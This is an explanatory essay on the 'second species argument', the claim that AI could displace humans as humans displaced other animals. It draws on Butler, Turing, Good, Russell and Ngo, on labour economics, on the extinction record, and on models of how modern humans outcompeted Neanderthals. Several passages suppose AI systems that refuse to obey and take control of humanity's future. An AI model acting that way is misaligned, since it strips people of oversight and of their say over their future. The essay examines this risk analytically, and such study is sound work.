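# Can humans keep pace with AI? Economic competition and the analogy with humans and other species

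## What is the argument that AI will leave people behind?

Humans have far more control than any other species over what happens to the Earth's land, water and animals. Many writers attribute this control to human intelligence, and some warn that if people build machines that think better than they do, those machines could end up with that control instead. There is also an economic worry that machines doing human work for less than a human wage could leave people without an income, because employers tend to buy work where it costs least. People without an income often have little influence.

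Both worries apply fully to artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which here means AI able to do all the economically valuable work that people can do. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) instead uses the term "general-purpose AI" for systems that quickly learn to perform at a high level in any task environment where humans can perform well, whether or not the work is paid. Much of the discussion also concerns AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks by themselves using tools such as a browser or a code editor. Such an agent could take over a whole job, while a simpler program only speeds up part of one.

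### The premises

Laid out in order, the argument runs as follows.

1. Humans dominate other species because of their superior cognitive abilities.
2. AI systems will surpass people in those abilities.
3. AI systems will also do people's work at a lower cost.
4. Whoever loses that competition loses income, and then influence.
5. People could therefore lose their hold on the future.

These premises make two arguments with the same conclusion. Premises 1 and 2 are about power. Together they form what writers on AI call the second species argument, that AI more capable than people could displace them from the dominant position they gained over other animals. Premises 3 and 4 are about markets, and express the fear that machines will price human labour out.

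Either half of the argument could be wrong and the other still right. Suppose an AI system could outplan any human organisation but cost ten times as much to run as the staff it might replace. Few firms would dismiss anyone, but a government might still pay for the system, and people would then have to worry about what it could do. Or suppose AI systems did every job for a few cents an hour and always obeyed orders. Wages might collapse, but some group of people, probably the owners of the machines or the officials who regulate them, would still make all the decisions.

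Premise 4 is also open to question, because losing income does not automatically mean losing influence. Retired people earn no wages, yet they vote in large numbers in most democracies. How much people can still demand after losing a job depends on the law, their vote and what they own, so the argument needs a reason to think those protections would weaken too.

*Second species argument for AI x-risk*, a 2024 AI Impacts wiki page by Katja Grace, Nathan Young and Josh Hart, is a compact statement of the power half of the argument ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). They argue that humans dominate other animals mainly because of superior cognitive abilities. For example, when people and animals want the same land, the people usually get it. If another "species" with better cognitive abilities appears, they continue, humans will lose control of the future, and the future will lose most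 of its value. Their last premise is that AI will be that species.

The middle step generalises from a single case, since only one species has ever dominated the planet in this way. It forecasts a loss of control and also judges that a future out of human hands would be a poor one. Somebody could accept the forecast and dispute the judgement. Grace, Young and Hart also list objections. Elephants are much more intelligent than moths but do not dominate them. A calculator is better than any human at arithmetic but dominates nothing, so "cognitive abilities" needs a narrower definition for the comparison to be useful. Another of their objections is that people may owe their position more to culture and stored knowledge than to individual brains.

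The AI Impacts premises also leave out the condition that one party displaces another only if the two want things they cannot both have. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, includes this condition in a passage that AI Impacts quotes, where he expects conflict between two species if both want the same thing and only one can have it. The thing he has in mind is dominance. Whether an AI system would want dominance, or anything else that brings it into conflict with people, is a separate question from how clever it is.

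### From Butler to Ngo

The comparison predates computers. In June 1863, four years after Charles Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, the writer Samuel Butler wrote to the Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, under the name "Cellarius". In the letter, *Darwin Among the Machines*, he asked which creature would succeed man in "the supremacy of the earth" and answered that "we are ourselves creating our own successors". He wrote that people would become to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man".

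Butler expected people to be better off as the machines' domestic animals than in their "present wild state", because the machines would need people to build, feed and repair them, just as people need cattle and sheep. He thought this dependence would last only until machines could reproduce, and he pointed out that machinery was already helping to make machinery. The letter is often comic (Butler imagines a fertile union between two steam engines), and it ends with a demand that people destroy every machine at once, so it is hard to know how much of it he meant. But it describes people losing control while their lives improve, whereas the AI Impacts version treats losing control and being worse off as going together.

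People in Butler's account don't lose their jobs either. He complained that more people every day were spending their lives tending machines, a form of servitude that still gives them plenty of work. He made the part of the argument about power, but not the part about markets.

In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for the BBC discussion programme The '51 Society, the mathematician Alan Turing (1951) thought it probable that machine thinking, once started, "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". At some stage, he went on, "we should have to expect the machines to take control". Turing does not explain in these sentences why the better thinker should end up in charge. Russell, who quotes them, believes that Turing had in mind machines pursuing fixed objectives that people had specified badly. On this reading, a very competent machine given a careless instruction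 could take control without becoming conscious.

The statistician I. J. Good (1959) argued in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* that a good enough machine could design a better one, that an "explosion" would follow, and that people would then no longer need to work. He left open whether the outcome would be utopia or extermination, and he thought it important to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) treated the loss of work as a problem. He expected unemployment "owing to the efficiency of low-grade robots", and thought that human scientists "might have to take a back seat". He proposed that the machines make political and economic suggestions, which they would need to do to make up for the trouble their own existence had caused.

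The best-known version is in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one again, and human intelligence would be left far behind. This removes the comfort in Butler's letter, since machines that design their successors no longer need people to do it (though they may need people for mines, factories and power stations for some time). Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The paper nevertheless opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

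Good's predicted dates were too early. In 1962 he guessed 1978, and in 1965 he thought an ultraintelligent machine would probably arrive within the twentieth century. These errors are a fair reason to distrust confident schedules, but they do little to weaken his argument, which doesn't depend on the year.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, gave the most familiar illustration of this argument in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. Some ten million years ago, he writes, the ancestors of the modern gorilla gave rise to the line that led to humans, "accidentally, to be sure" (quoted in Thomas Hemphill's review of the book). Gorillas today live where and how people allow them to. Russell's "gorilla problem" is whether humans can keep "their supremacy and autonomy" in a world with machines substantially more intelligent than they are.

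Losing supremacy is different from losing autonomy. A small country beside a large one has no supremacy but may still run its own affairs. In a 2024 commentary in the Taipei Times, Edoardo Campanella of the Harvard Kennedy School argued that people should care more about preserving their autonomy than their supremacy. Russell's idea of power is closer to autonomy than to rank. In the 2022 essay, he defines it as "the ability to achieve one's objectives regardless of the objectives and actions of others". The same essay cautions against taking the gorilla comparison to mean that AI will overtake people at a single moment. Russell doesn't expect this because AI's capabilities vary so much between kinds of task that he considers a single scale of intelligence useless for comparing machines with people.

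The name "second species argument" comes from the AI researcher Richard Ngo. In *AGI safety from first principles*, Ngo (2020) wrote that humanity might become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth if AI systems "don't want to obey us". He called this simple version plausible but found that it rests on vague concepts, so he replaced it with a chain of four claims: people will build AIs much more intelligent than themselves, those AIs will be autonomous agents pursuing large-scale goals, their goals will conflict with human ones, and the AIs will therefore gain control of humanity's future. He argued only that the whole chain has a significant chance of coming true "without a concerted effort to prevent it".

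From Butler to Ngo, the argument's conclusion became weaker and its steps became clearer. Butler thought no philosophical mind could doubt that the machines would rule. In 2024 the philosopher Carlsmith still regarded the species comparison as the most succinct argument for AI risk, but he described it as "very far from airtight logic". That seems right about the short version. These writers reason from an analogy, and none of them measures how more and less capable species actually fare against each other.

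### What the market half means

The market half of the argument is about what buyers pay. In this debate, *economic efficiency* means the output of a given quality obtained per unit of cost. If a translator charges $50 for a page and an AI system produces an equally good page for $5, the system is ten times as efficient. The comparison has to hold quality fixed. If the AI system's page needs $45 of human correction to match the translator's, it also costs $50.

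A party has an *absolute advantage* when it produces more of a good than another party from the same inputs. A lawyer who can write eight letters in a day has an absolute advantage over a clerk who can write four. *Opportunity cost* is the value of the best alternative that someone gives up by using a resource. If the lawyer could draft four contracts in that day, she gives up half a contract for each letter. A party has a *comparative advantage* when it produces a good at a lower opportunity cost than another party, even if it is less productive at everything. The clerk can draft only one contract a day, so he gives up a quarter of a contract for each letter. He therefore has the comparative advantage in letters, although the lawyer is faster at both jobs.

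Premise 3 is only that AI will be the more efficient producer. This does not imply that people would have no work, since the clerk is worse at everything and still has something to offer. But the work might not pay enough to live on. The *subsistence wage* is the lowest wage on which a person can stay alive. If food, shelter and fuel for one person cost $6 a day, a job that pays $4 a day is not enough. This is why people who fear the market half so often mention the horse, which engines replaced on roads and farms.

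The last term, the *labour share*, is the part of national income paid for work rather than to owners of capital. If a country has an income of $100 billion and pays $60 billion in wages, its labour share is 60%. The labour share matters because AI could make the world far richer without making workers richer. Russell calculates that giving everyone on Earth the living standard of the eighty-eighth percentile in the United States would raise world output from $76 trillion to $750 trillion a year. At a discount rate of 5%, the extra $674 trillion a year is worth about $13.5 quadrillion today (674 trillion divided by 0.05), which is why companies and governments would press on despite the risks.

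Russell's figures don't show how the income would be divided. If the labour share were 60% before the change, to use an illustrative figure, workers would earn about $46 trillion of the original $76 trillion. If their share then fell to 6% while output rose to $750 trillion, they would earn about $45 trillion, and the gains would go to owners. What workers could buy would also depend on prices. Russell expects land, and perhaps raw materials, to become relatively more expensive, which would raise the cost of living. He also expects human attention, which people can sell, to become relatively more expensive.

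### Three ways to keep pace

"Keeping pace with AI" can mean doing as much work as AI does, as well and as fast. It can also mean earning a living alongside AI, or keeping a say in what happens, including the ability to refuse.

People often lose their ability to match machines' output, their living, or their say in decisions without losing the other two. IBM's chess program Deep Blue defeated the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and strong players can no longer match machines at chess, but they still make money from the game and decide the rules of their tournaments. A population on a generous state income would have a living without matching AI's output, but its say would depend on who could stop the payments. Butler's well-fed domestic humans have a living but no say. So evidence that AI outperforms people at some task shows only that they have fallen behind in output, and a forecast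 about wages does not by itself show who will govern.

People often make three replies to the argument. The first is that people decide what AI systems are for, so the systems need not become rivals. The second is that people can act together through states, companies and laws in a way that gorillas never could. The third is that people can restrict, correct or switch off the systems they build. All three mainly address the part of the argument about power, although coordination could also cover taxes and public incomes. An AI system that follows its instructions perfectly may still do a translator's work for a tenth of her fee, so anyone who expects her to keep earning needs a further argument about markets.

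## What has human dominance done to other species?

The second species argument begins with the claim that humans dominate other animals. Ecologists can measure this dominance by comparing *biomass*, the combined weight of a group's living members. *The global biomass of wild mammals* (Greenspoon, Krieger and colleagues, 2023) estimates that wild land mammals weigh about 20 million tonnes in total, or 3 kg for each person alive, and wild marine mammals about 40 million tonnes. People weigh about 390 million tonnes and their livestock about 630 million. The world's dogs weigh as much as all wild land mammals, according to Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world's mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025).

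The figures for wild animals are the least certain, because global population counts exist for only about 6% of land species and a statistical model estimates the rest. Santini and other critics used local population densities instead and estimated 55 million tonnes for just 158 species. In *Reply to Santini et al*, Greenspoon, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) objected that ten species make up about 85% of that weight and that the method implies far more animals than specialists think exist. Even the critics' estimate is small compared with the billion tonnes of people and livestock.

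About 100,000 years ago, land mammals weighed around 120 million tonnes in total, and practically all of them were wild. They now weigh about 1,040 million tonnes, of which only 20 million are wild. The wild part fell by more than 80%, while the total rose more than eightfold because people used fossil fuels, fertiliser and better crops to produce food that wild mammals never had. The starting figure rests on one estimate from 2008, and *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* says that many who repeat it ignore its uncertainty. If the true figure was higher, wild mammals have lost even more.

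### Land and plant growth

Almost every land animal depends on plants, directly or through its prey, so ecologists estimate how much plant growth people leave for other species. They start with the growth that would occur if nobody used the land, then subtract what people harvest, what harvesting destroys, and what converting the land to other uses prevents.

Matej, Weidinger and colleagues (2025), in *A global land-use data cube 1992–2020*, put the human share at 19% in 2020, with 36% in Europe and 14% in North America. Cropland, grazing land, managed forest and built-up areas together covered about 64% of the land they mapped, but their grazing category includes open woodland and other leftover land that livestock may use only occasionally.

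The cropland figures show most clearly how an increase in production can benefit only the producer. Fields now grow about 10% more plant matter than wild vegetation would in the same places, because of inputs such as irrigation and fertiliser. But people take so much that other species are left with only 32% of what they would have had without farming.

It is harder to say how much damage this does. *Breaching planetary boundaries* (Stenzel, Ben Uri and colleagues, 2025) combined the human share of plant growth with a measure of ecological disruption. It found that 60% of the world's land has passed a local threshold for ecosystem health, and put 38% at high risk of degradation. These results come from simulations and estimated thresholds, so they are a better guide to the pressure on ecosystems than to the number of species that will disappear.

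### Who killed the large mammals?

The biggest losses among large animals began long before farming. Only 11 of 57 species of plant-eating land mammal weighing a tonne or more survived the last 50,000 years or so (Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues, 2024, *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions*). The extinct species include mammoths, giant ground sloths and a giant marsupial. Australia lost every land species weighing 50 kg or more.

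The climate also changed greatly in this period, and researchers have argued for decades about which cause mattered more. Svenning and colleagues blame people, for three main reasons. First, earlier ice ages were as severe but did not selectively wipe out large mammals. Elephants or their relatives, for example, had lived in Europe continuously for 18 million years. Second, the extinctions came at different times in different places, mostly between 60,000 and 40,000 years ago in Australia but about 600 years ago in New Zealand. In places with no earlier human relatives, the well-dated extinctions fall around or after the arrival of modern humans. Third, large animals breed slowly, so even moderate hunting can gradually reduce their numbers, which would explain why small species mostly survived.

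Global statistics support this view. *Global late Quaternary megafauna extinctions linked to humans, not climate change* (Sandom, Faurby and colleagues, 2014) compared losses country by country and found that they followed the history of human settlement. *Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna* (Bergman, Pedersen and colleagues, 2023) used genetic data to infer past population sizes for 139 surviving large mammal species and found steep prehistoric declines in more than 90% of them. The two studies are not fully independent of each other or of the 2024 review, since Jens-Christian Svenning is an author of all three, but the review also cites other groups that reached the same result.

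Other researchers are not persuaded. Cardini (2025), in *Destructive by nature?*, says the question is still debated, and *Smilodon sabertooth bite marks, new perspectives on prey-predator models* calls the South American evidence inconclusive. The case is weakest in Australia, because nobody has found a site there where people killed these animals. One cut leg bone had seemed to show butchery, but *Australia’s First Peoples* concludes that somebody probably cut it after it had dried out or fossilized. On balance, people look like the main cause worldwide, mostly because climate explains the timing on the islands so poorly, but the question is still open for some continents.

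If Svenning and colleagues are right, hunting did most of this damage. But hunting is a poor model for competition with AI, because people hunted mammoths for food and an AI system has no use for people as food. Species that suffered because people wanted something other than to eat them are a closer comparison.

### How a species can lose without a fight

Two species that live on the same limiting resource in the same way cannot coexist indefinitely, a principle ecologists call *competitive exclusion*.

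Suppose two kinds of grazing animal live on an island with one kind of grass. The first needs 40 kg of grass per hectare to keep its numbers steady. The second is less efficient and needs 60 kg. At first there is plenty of grass, so both populations grow, until they have eaten it down to 60 kg and the second stops growing. The first keeps growing and eats the grass down to 40 kg. Below 60 kg, births in the second population no longer make up for deaths, so it heads toward extinction. This happens even though the two kinds never fight and the second gets no worse at grazing.

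The second grazer could survive if it ate a different plant, if it lived on a hillside that the first could not climb, or if something held the first grazer back. In real grasslands, large herbivores hold back dominant plants by eating them, which helps weaker plants survive.

People and most wild species do not compete in this strict sense, because they don't eat the same things. A farmer who clears a forest has no interest in the leaves that its beetles eat, but when he replaces the trees with soybeans, the beetles still lose their food. Scientists have named about a million species of insect, and few of them have ever been worth hunting. For most species on land, the danger from people is mainly the loss of habitat and food. Direct killing has mattered more in the sea, where whaling and hunting cut the biomass of marine mammals to about a fifth of its earlier level, according to *The biomass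 distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018). On land, hunting still empties some tropical forests of large animals before anyone clears the trees.

The farmer doesn't have to dislike beetles to harm them. This matters for the argument about AI because a more capable party can do great harm to a weaker one while pursuing an unrelated goal, if it needs what the weaker one lives on and has no reason to leave it alone.

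### Four fates

Species that met humans fared very differently from one another, and some are extinct. Svenning and colleagues count 134 species of land mammal weighing 100 kg or more that have disappeared since the late Ice Age. Many birds also disappeared in that time, including the giant moas of New Zealand.

Others survive in protected remnants of their old range. Mountain gorillas, for instance, live mainly in a few national parks in central Africa, where people decide how much forest the gorillas keep. *Reconstructing the degree of mammal defaunation throughout the Caatinga* compared the mammals that should live at 73 sites in the Caatinga, a dry forest region in Brazil, with those that do. The average weight of mammals at a site had fallen from about 390 kg to 90 kg, and the sites with the most animals left were in protected areas.

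Some animals became far more numerous because people breed them. Cattle make up about 38% of the weight of all mammals, and humans about 36%. The aurochs, the wild ancestor of cattle, is extinct. Chickens and other poultry make up about 71% of the weight of all birds, although Our World in Data warns that estimates for wild birds vary so much that the true share could be from 56% to 86%.

A few wild species do well around people without deliberate help. House mice and brown rats have followed people to almost every part of the world, and city pigeons live on what people drop. The same biomass accounts, which list rats and mice with pets, put their total mass at only roughly a tenth of that of cats, which is 2.3 million tonnes. Larger animals can do well too. Scientific American's *All of Humanity Weighs Six Times as Much as All Wild Mammals* reports that wild boar benefited when people drove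 out wolves.

By weight or by numbers, cattle and chickens are among the most successful animals that have ever lived. But biomass counts a hen in a cage exactly as it counts a hen in a field. Farmers usually slaughter a meat chicken at about six weeks old, although chickens can live for several years, and they also decide what it eats and how much space it has. A broiler chicken is just as much a domestic animal as the horses and dogs in Samuel Butler's letter. (Working horses, whose numbers fell when engines became cheaper, are a warning of a different kind.)

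### What decided which fate

Overlapping needs explain much of how other species have fared under human dominance. Wolves eat sheep and deer that people want, and bison need land that people want to farm. Rats need little that people would miss, and they breed faster than people can kill them.

Being useful to humans helped an animal survive only when somebody controlled the supply, which meant controlling the animal too. People valued both mammoths and aurochs for their meat. Mammoth hunters had nothing to gain by sparing an animal that the next band could kill, but herders who owned cattle, the domesticated descendants of aurochs, gained by keeping them alive and letting them breed.

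Human preference and law can override both. Since the early 1960s, Europe's wolf population has grown more than eighteenfold and its European bison population more than 160-fold. Svenning and colleagues attribute this growth to greater human tolerance, and wolves did not become more useful over that period. However, the recoveries are mostly in richer regions and have already led to calls for culling. Worldwide, about 47% of mammal species weighing 10 kg or more are vulnerable or endangered.

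Timing may have mattered too. Large mammals fared best in Africa and southern Asia, where the ancestors of modern humans had long lived, and worst in places where skilled hunters arrived suddenly. Animals that met early humans may have had time to adapt as human hunting improved, or the most vulnerable species in those regions may have already died out. If the first explanation is right, the weaker party is more likely to survive when the stronger one arrives slowly.

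The record is worrying for any group losing to a more capable one, but extinction is not the only outcome. The weaker group can survive on what the stronger one doesn't want, or because the stronger one finds it useful or likes having it around. It doesn't have much say in any of these cases. Rats come closest to living on their own terms, but even they live on what people throw away. Unlike the wolves that laws protect, people can lobby for their own protection, and unlike bison, they can own land. They therefore start from a stronger position than any animal did, at least for as long as their laws and property rights hold.

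### Elephants and moths

This evidence shows what human dominance did to other species, but not that intelligence caused that dominance. The example of elephants and moths in AI Impacts' list of objections is a reason to doubt that it did.

The biomass figures support the objection, because ranking animals by total weight gives a very different order from ranking them by intelligence. Arthropods, the group that includes insects, spiders and crustaceans, make up about half the weight of all animals. All termites combined weigh nearly as much as all people, and so does a single species of Antarctic krill. Most of the elephant family died out despite its intelligence, with especially heavy losses when modern humans spread.

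Weight alone is a poor measure of dominance, though. People decide what grows on whole continents, which is far more than the mound a termite colony controls. Milo (2025) finds that the movement of human biomass around the planet is about 40 times that of all wild birds, land arthropods and wild land mammals combined. Elephants and moths also want such different things that they rarely compete. An elephant's intelligence might matter more against a rival that wanted the same trees, but an elephant still can't plant a forest or build a fence.

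The objection therefore refutes the general rule that the cleverer species dominates, but leaves open the narrower claim that abilities beyond some level, or of a particular kind, let a species take over resources that others depend on. Even among humans, though, intelligence may not be the whole explanation. Earlier kinds of human, including Neanderthals, also hunted very large animals but did not cause extinctions on this scale. Svenning and colleagues suggest that modern humans differed in culture and population density.

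## Did humans win by brainpower, culture or trade?

Modern humans have existed for about 300,000 years, but for most of that time they had little effect on other species. Most of the large-animal extinctions came in roughly the last 50,000 years, people took up farming about 12,000 years ago, and writing is only about 5,000 years old. Human brains had reached roughly their present size long before any of this. If brainpower were enough to dominate the planet, people should have done so much sooner.

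The delay matters because the second species argument assumes that people dominate through superior cognitive abilities. Researchers disagree about whether the decisive advantage was individual reasoning, the knowledge that groups build up over generations, or trade. If it was knowledge or trade, a machine that reasons better than any one person might still not replace people.

### The cognitive niche

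Most living things have defences that change only as fast as they evolve. A tortoise has a shell, an antelope runs fast, and many plants are poisonous. In 1987 the anthropologists John Tooby and Irven DeVore proposed that human ancestors made their living by reasoning their way around such defences, and they called this way of life the *cognitive niche*. A hunter who notices that antelope always take the same path to water can dig a pit on the path. The antelope would need many generations to evolve a defence against the pit, and by then the hunters would have devised other methods.

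Pinker (2010), in *The cognitive niche*, argued that intelligence, cooperation and language evolved together because each made the others more useful. Language lets a hunter share what he knows, and cooperation gives him a reason to do so. According to Why Evolution Is True's *Did humans evolve to fill a “cognitive niche”?* (2010), Pinker also suggests that eating meat helped, both by feeding a growing brain and by rewarding intelligence, since catching animals takes more of it than gathering fruit.

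Of the three explanations, brainpower is the closest to the premise about cognitive abilities. It explains well why prey could not keep up with people, but it explains the long delay less well, because people with much the same brains lived for more than 200,000 years before the worst of the extinctions. A defender could answer that good ideas took time to accumulate, but that would give much of the credit to the accumulation of ideas rather than to brainpower itself.

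### Knowledge that no one person could invent

In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills starved at Cooper Creek in the Australian interior, where the Yandruwandha people had lived for generations. The Yandruwandha ate nardoo, a fern whose spore cases they made into flour. The explorers ate it too, but they did not prepare it the local way, which probably weakened them. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich retells the story in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), where he argues that people depend on *cumulative culture*, the knowledge and tools that generations improve beyond what one individual could invent.

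Bitter manioc, another of Henrich's examples, is a root that contains cyanide. Long soaking and toasting make it edible, but *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture* points out that amounts of cyanide too small to taste still cause serious illness over the years. A clever cook who skipped a tedious step would notice nothing wrong, so copying one's elders is safer here than thinking for oneself. According to the same paper, people of fairly modest intelligence who invent and select practices over many generations can produce better solutions than any single genius.

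*Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann et al., 2007) compared 105 children aged two and a half with 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans on the same set of tests. On tests about the physical world, such as remembering where the tester had hidden a reward or choosing the right tool, the children and the chimpanzees both got about 68% right and the orangutans 59%. On social tests, such as following someone's gaze or copying a solution, the children got about 74% right and the apes only about a third.

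Toddlers were no better than chimpanzees at physical reasoning but already far better at learning from others. The physical reasoning result may not hold for adults, because the children still had years of development ahead. The tester was also always human, which may have put the apes at a disadvantage in the social tests.

In *Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture* (2012), Lewis Dean and colleagues studied how culture accumulates by giving groups of children, chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys a puzzle box with three stages. Players slid a door, then pressed a button to slide it further, then turned a dial to slide it further still, and each stage gave a better reward. After 30 hours, only one of 33 chimpanzees had reached the last stage, and no capuchin reached it in 53 hours. The children, aged three and four, had two and a half hours,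 and in five of their eight groups at least two children reached it. They taught each other, copied each other's moves and shared the stickers they won, which the chimpanzees and capuchins hardly did.

Individual brainpower still matters. *Representational capacity shapes both the “whether” and “how” of social learning* describes a model in which only agents of middling ability come to learn from one another, because those that know too little have nothing reliable to copy and those that know a great deal have little need to copy. Culture may also have shaped brainpower. *The origins of human cumulative culture* proposes that people evolved their advanced cognitive abilities because they already depended on culture.

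### Does a larger population know more?

Rising seas cut Tasmania off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the roughly 4,000 Tasmanians had one of the simplest toolkits ever recorded, with about two dozen items. Archaeologists have found bone tools in older Tasmanian sites but not in recent ones. In a 2004 paper, Henrich attributed the loss to the size of the population.

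In his model each learner tries to copy the most skilled person in the group. Most fall short, but a few do better by luck or insight. From one generation to the next, average skill changes by

−α + β(0.577 + ln N)

where α is how far the typical learner falls short of the expert, β is how much learners' results vary, and N is the number of learners. A larger group has more chances of a lucky improvement, so skill rises if N is above a threshold and falls if it is below. Suppose α is seven times β for a simple tool and nine times β for a difficult one. The simple tool then needs about 620 learners and the difficult one about 4,550. A population of 4,000 would keep the first and slowly lose the second, without anyone becoming less intelligent.

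Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd tested the idea on fishing tools in *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (2010). They compared ten island societies around the time of early European contact and found that larger populations had more kinds of tool, and more complex ones. Malekula had about 1,100 people and 13 kinds of tool, Tonga had about 17,500 people and 55 kinds, and Hawaii had about 275,000 people and 71 kinds. But ten societies is a small sample, and some don't fit the pattern. The Trobriand Islands had more people than Yap but less than half as many kinds of tool.

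Vaesen, Collard and colleagues rejected the population explanation for prehistory in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016). They criticised Henrich's model and a 2009 model by Adam Powell and colleagues, which used population to explain when complex tools and art appeared in different regions. According to Leiden University's summary, *Population size fails to explain the evolution of complex culture* (2016), the archaeological evidence does not show that modern behaviour emerged while populations were growing or that population size directly affects the rate of innovation, and the Tasmanian record contradicts the models' predictions.

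The criticism does not affect the experiments with children and apes, which are the better evidence that people depend on cumulative culture. But it does mean that nobody knows how much faster a larger group would add to its knowledge.

### How trade could have beaten the Neanderthals

The extinction of the Neanderthals is the closest thing we have to a test of whether brainpower or some other advantage let humans win. Neanderthals had lived in Europe for hundreds of thousands of years when modern humans arrived about 45,000 years ago. The Neanderthals were gone within about 5,000 years, according to Stanford University's *Human culture, not smarts, may have overwhelmed Neanderthals, say Stanford researchers* (2016). Their brains were larger than those of modern humans. Brain size is a rough guide to intelligence, particularly since Neanderthals also had heavier bodies, but the comparison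 doesn't support the idea that modern humans won because they had bigger brains.

*How trade saved humanity from biological exclusion* (Horan, Bulte and Shogren, 2005) proposes that modern humans outcompeted Neanderthals because they divided up their work and traded. In the model, as described in The Economist's *Homo economicus?* (2005), both species start with the same fertility, death rate and hunting ability, but modern humans specialise. Their best hunters hunt, their poor hunters make clothes and tools, and the two groups exchange what they produce. This gives modern humans more meat, so they have more children. Since both species hunt the same limited game, the Neanderthals have less to eat and their numbers fall.

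A simplified example with invented numbers shows why the better hunters can lose. A band has five good hunters, who can each bring home 4 kg of meat in a full day, and five poor hunters, who can each bring home 1 kg. The band also needs enough craft work each day to occupy five people full time, and everyone is equally good at it. If everyone spends half the day hunting and half on craft work, the band gets 12.5 kg of meat, or 1.25 kg each. If the good hunters hunt all day and the poor hunters do all the craft work, the band gets 20 kg, or 2 kg each.

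Suppose that Neanderthals have the same mix of people but hunt 20% better and do not specialise. They get 1.5 kg each. Both species need 1 kg per person to keep their numbers steady. As the two populations grow, game becomes scarce and each hunt yields less. Once catches have fallen by a third, the Neanderthal population stops growing, but modern humans still get 1.33 kg each, so their population keeps growing until catches have fallen by half. By then Neanderthals get only 0.75 kg each, and their numbers are falling. This is competitive exclusion, as with the two grazers on the island, except that the winner is worse at hunting. To survive in this example, the Neanderthals would have to hunt 60% better than modern humans.

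In the economists' simulations, Neanderthals died out between 2,500 and 30,000 years after the competition began, depending on the numbers used. The Economist observed that the actual extinction falls within this range, but a range that wide would fit almost any date archaeologists might have found.

It is puzzling that Neanderthals did not take up trade if it was so useful. In *Coevolutionary Investments in Human Speech and Trade*, Horan, Bulte and Shogren (2006) argued that people gain from specialising only if enough others trade. For example, if someone gets 10 units of food by producing it all himself, but 13 by specialising when he finds a partner and 7 when he does not, he gains from specialising only if his chance of finding a partner is above one half. A population in which few people trade can therefore stay that way, although everyone would be better off if they all traded. Partners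 are easier to find where people live closer together, which they think gave modern humans in Africa a better start. They also argue that speech and trade encouraged each other, and that the Neanderthal vocal tract could not have produced modern speech.

The archaeological evidence for the trade explanation is thin. A press release on Newswise cites raw materials that early modern humans in Europe brought in from far away, and The Economist adds sea-shell jewellery from sites far from any coast and dwellings with separate areas for different uses. People could have traded the materials and shells, given them as gifts or carried them on their own journeys, and Horan and colleagues concede in the 2006 paper that nobody knows what early exchange was like. The claim that Neanderthals did not trade rests on a lack of evidence that they did. An economics blogger at Econlib complained that the 2005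 paper had far more mathematics than convincing evidence, which seems fair. The model shows only that trade could have been enough to displace the Neanderthals.

A more advanced culture could also have been enough for modern humans to displace Neanderthals. Gilpin, Feldman and Aoki, in *An ecocultural model predicts Neanderthal extinction through competition with modern humans*, modelled two competing species whose numbers depend partly on their level of culture. In their model, a small group of modern humans can displace a much larger Neanderthal population if the modern humans' culture is advanced enough, even when the two species are equally intelligent. They acknowledge that a sizable minority of archaeologists doubt that modern humans had the more advanced culture.

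### A small advantage can be enough

The economist Angus Chu (2022), in *Natural Selection and Neanderthal Extinction in a Malthusian Economy*, left out both trade and culture. His model is Malthusian, which means that people turn extra food into extra children until food per person falls back to the level that keeps numbers steady. He gives each group a score,

Ω = γθlᵅ / ρ

where θ is how productively the group hunts and gathers, l is how much each person works, γ is how strongly people prefer having children to eating more themselves, and ρ is how much food it takes to raise a child. The exponent α is the importance of labour, relative to land, in getting food.

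The outcome depends on how the groups divide the land, which Chu describes with a number φ between 0 and 1. If φ is 0, each group keeps half the land regardless of its population, and both survive. If φ is 1, each group gets land in proportion to its population, and the group with the higher score keeps gaining land until the other is extinct, however small the difference in scores. At values in between, both survive in unequal numbers. If α is 0.5 and one group's score is 1% higher, that group ends up 22% larger than the other when φ is 0.9 and about seven times as large when φ is 0.99.

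A small advantage takes a long time to have a large effect, though. When φ is 1, an advantage of 1% changes the ratio between the groups by 1% per generation. Two populations that start at equal size would differ only about sevenfold after 200 generations, or roughly 5,000 years. An advantage of 5% would make the ratio about 17,000 to one in the same time, which is closer to what happened to the Neanderthals.

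In this model, a group can win without being smarter or even richer. Chu thinks Neanderthals may have been the more productive hunters and lost because they had fewer children. Modern humans would then have eaten less per person than the Neanderthals they replaced. The replacement was also incomplete, since people outside Africa still carry roughly 2% Neanderthal DNA. In *A Malthusian Model of Hybridization in Human Evolution*, Chu (2025) adds interbreeding and finds that people of mixed ancestry could have displaced both original groups.

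### What each explanation predicts for AI

If humans won by individual reasoning, an AI system that reasoned much better than people could be dangerous on its own. Laws and security procedures change slowly, and such a system might get around them as human hunters got around the antelope's speed. But people can study what went wrong and change their defences much faster than antelope can, so a slight advantage in reasoning might not be enough.

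If people won by cumulative culture, a brilliant machine that had to start from nothing would be about as helpless as Burke and Wills. But developers train AI systems on a vast store of human writing, so the systems start with more of other people's knowledge than anyone could read in a lifetime. A commenter in the forum discussion *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* doubted that someone with today's code and computing power could have done much in 1950, without an internet to train on. On this view, much of what AI systems can do comes from human culture. That doesn't protect people, since the systems can keep using what they have learned, but it means nobody can infer from the systems' present knowledge how fast they would add to it alone.

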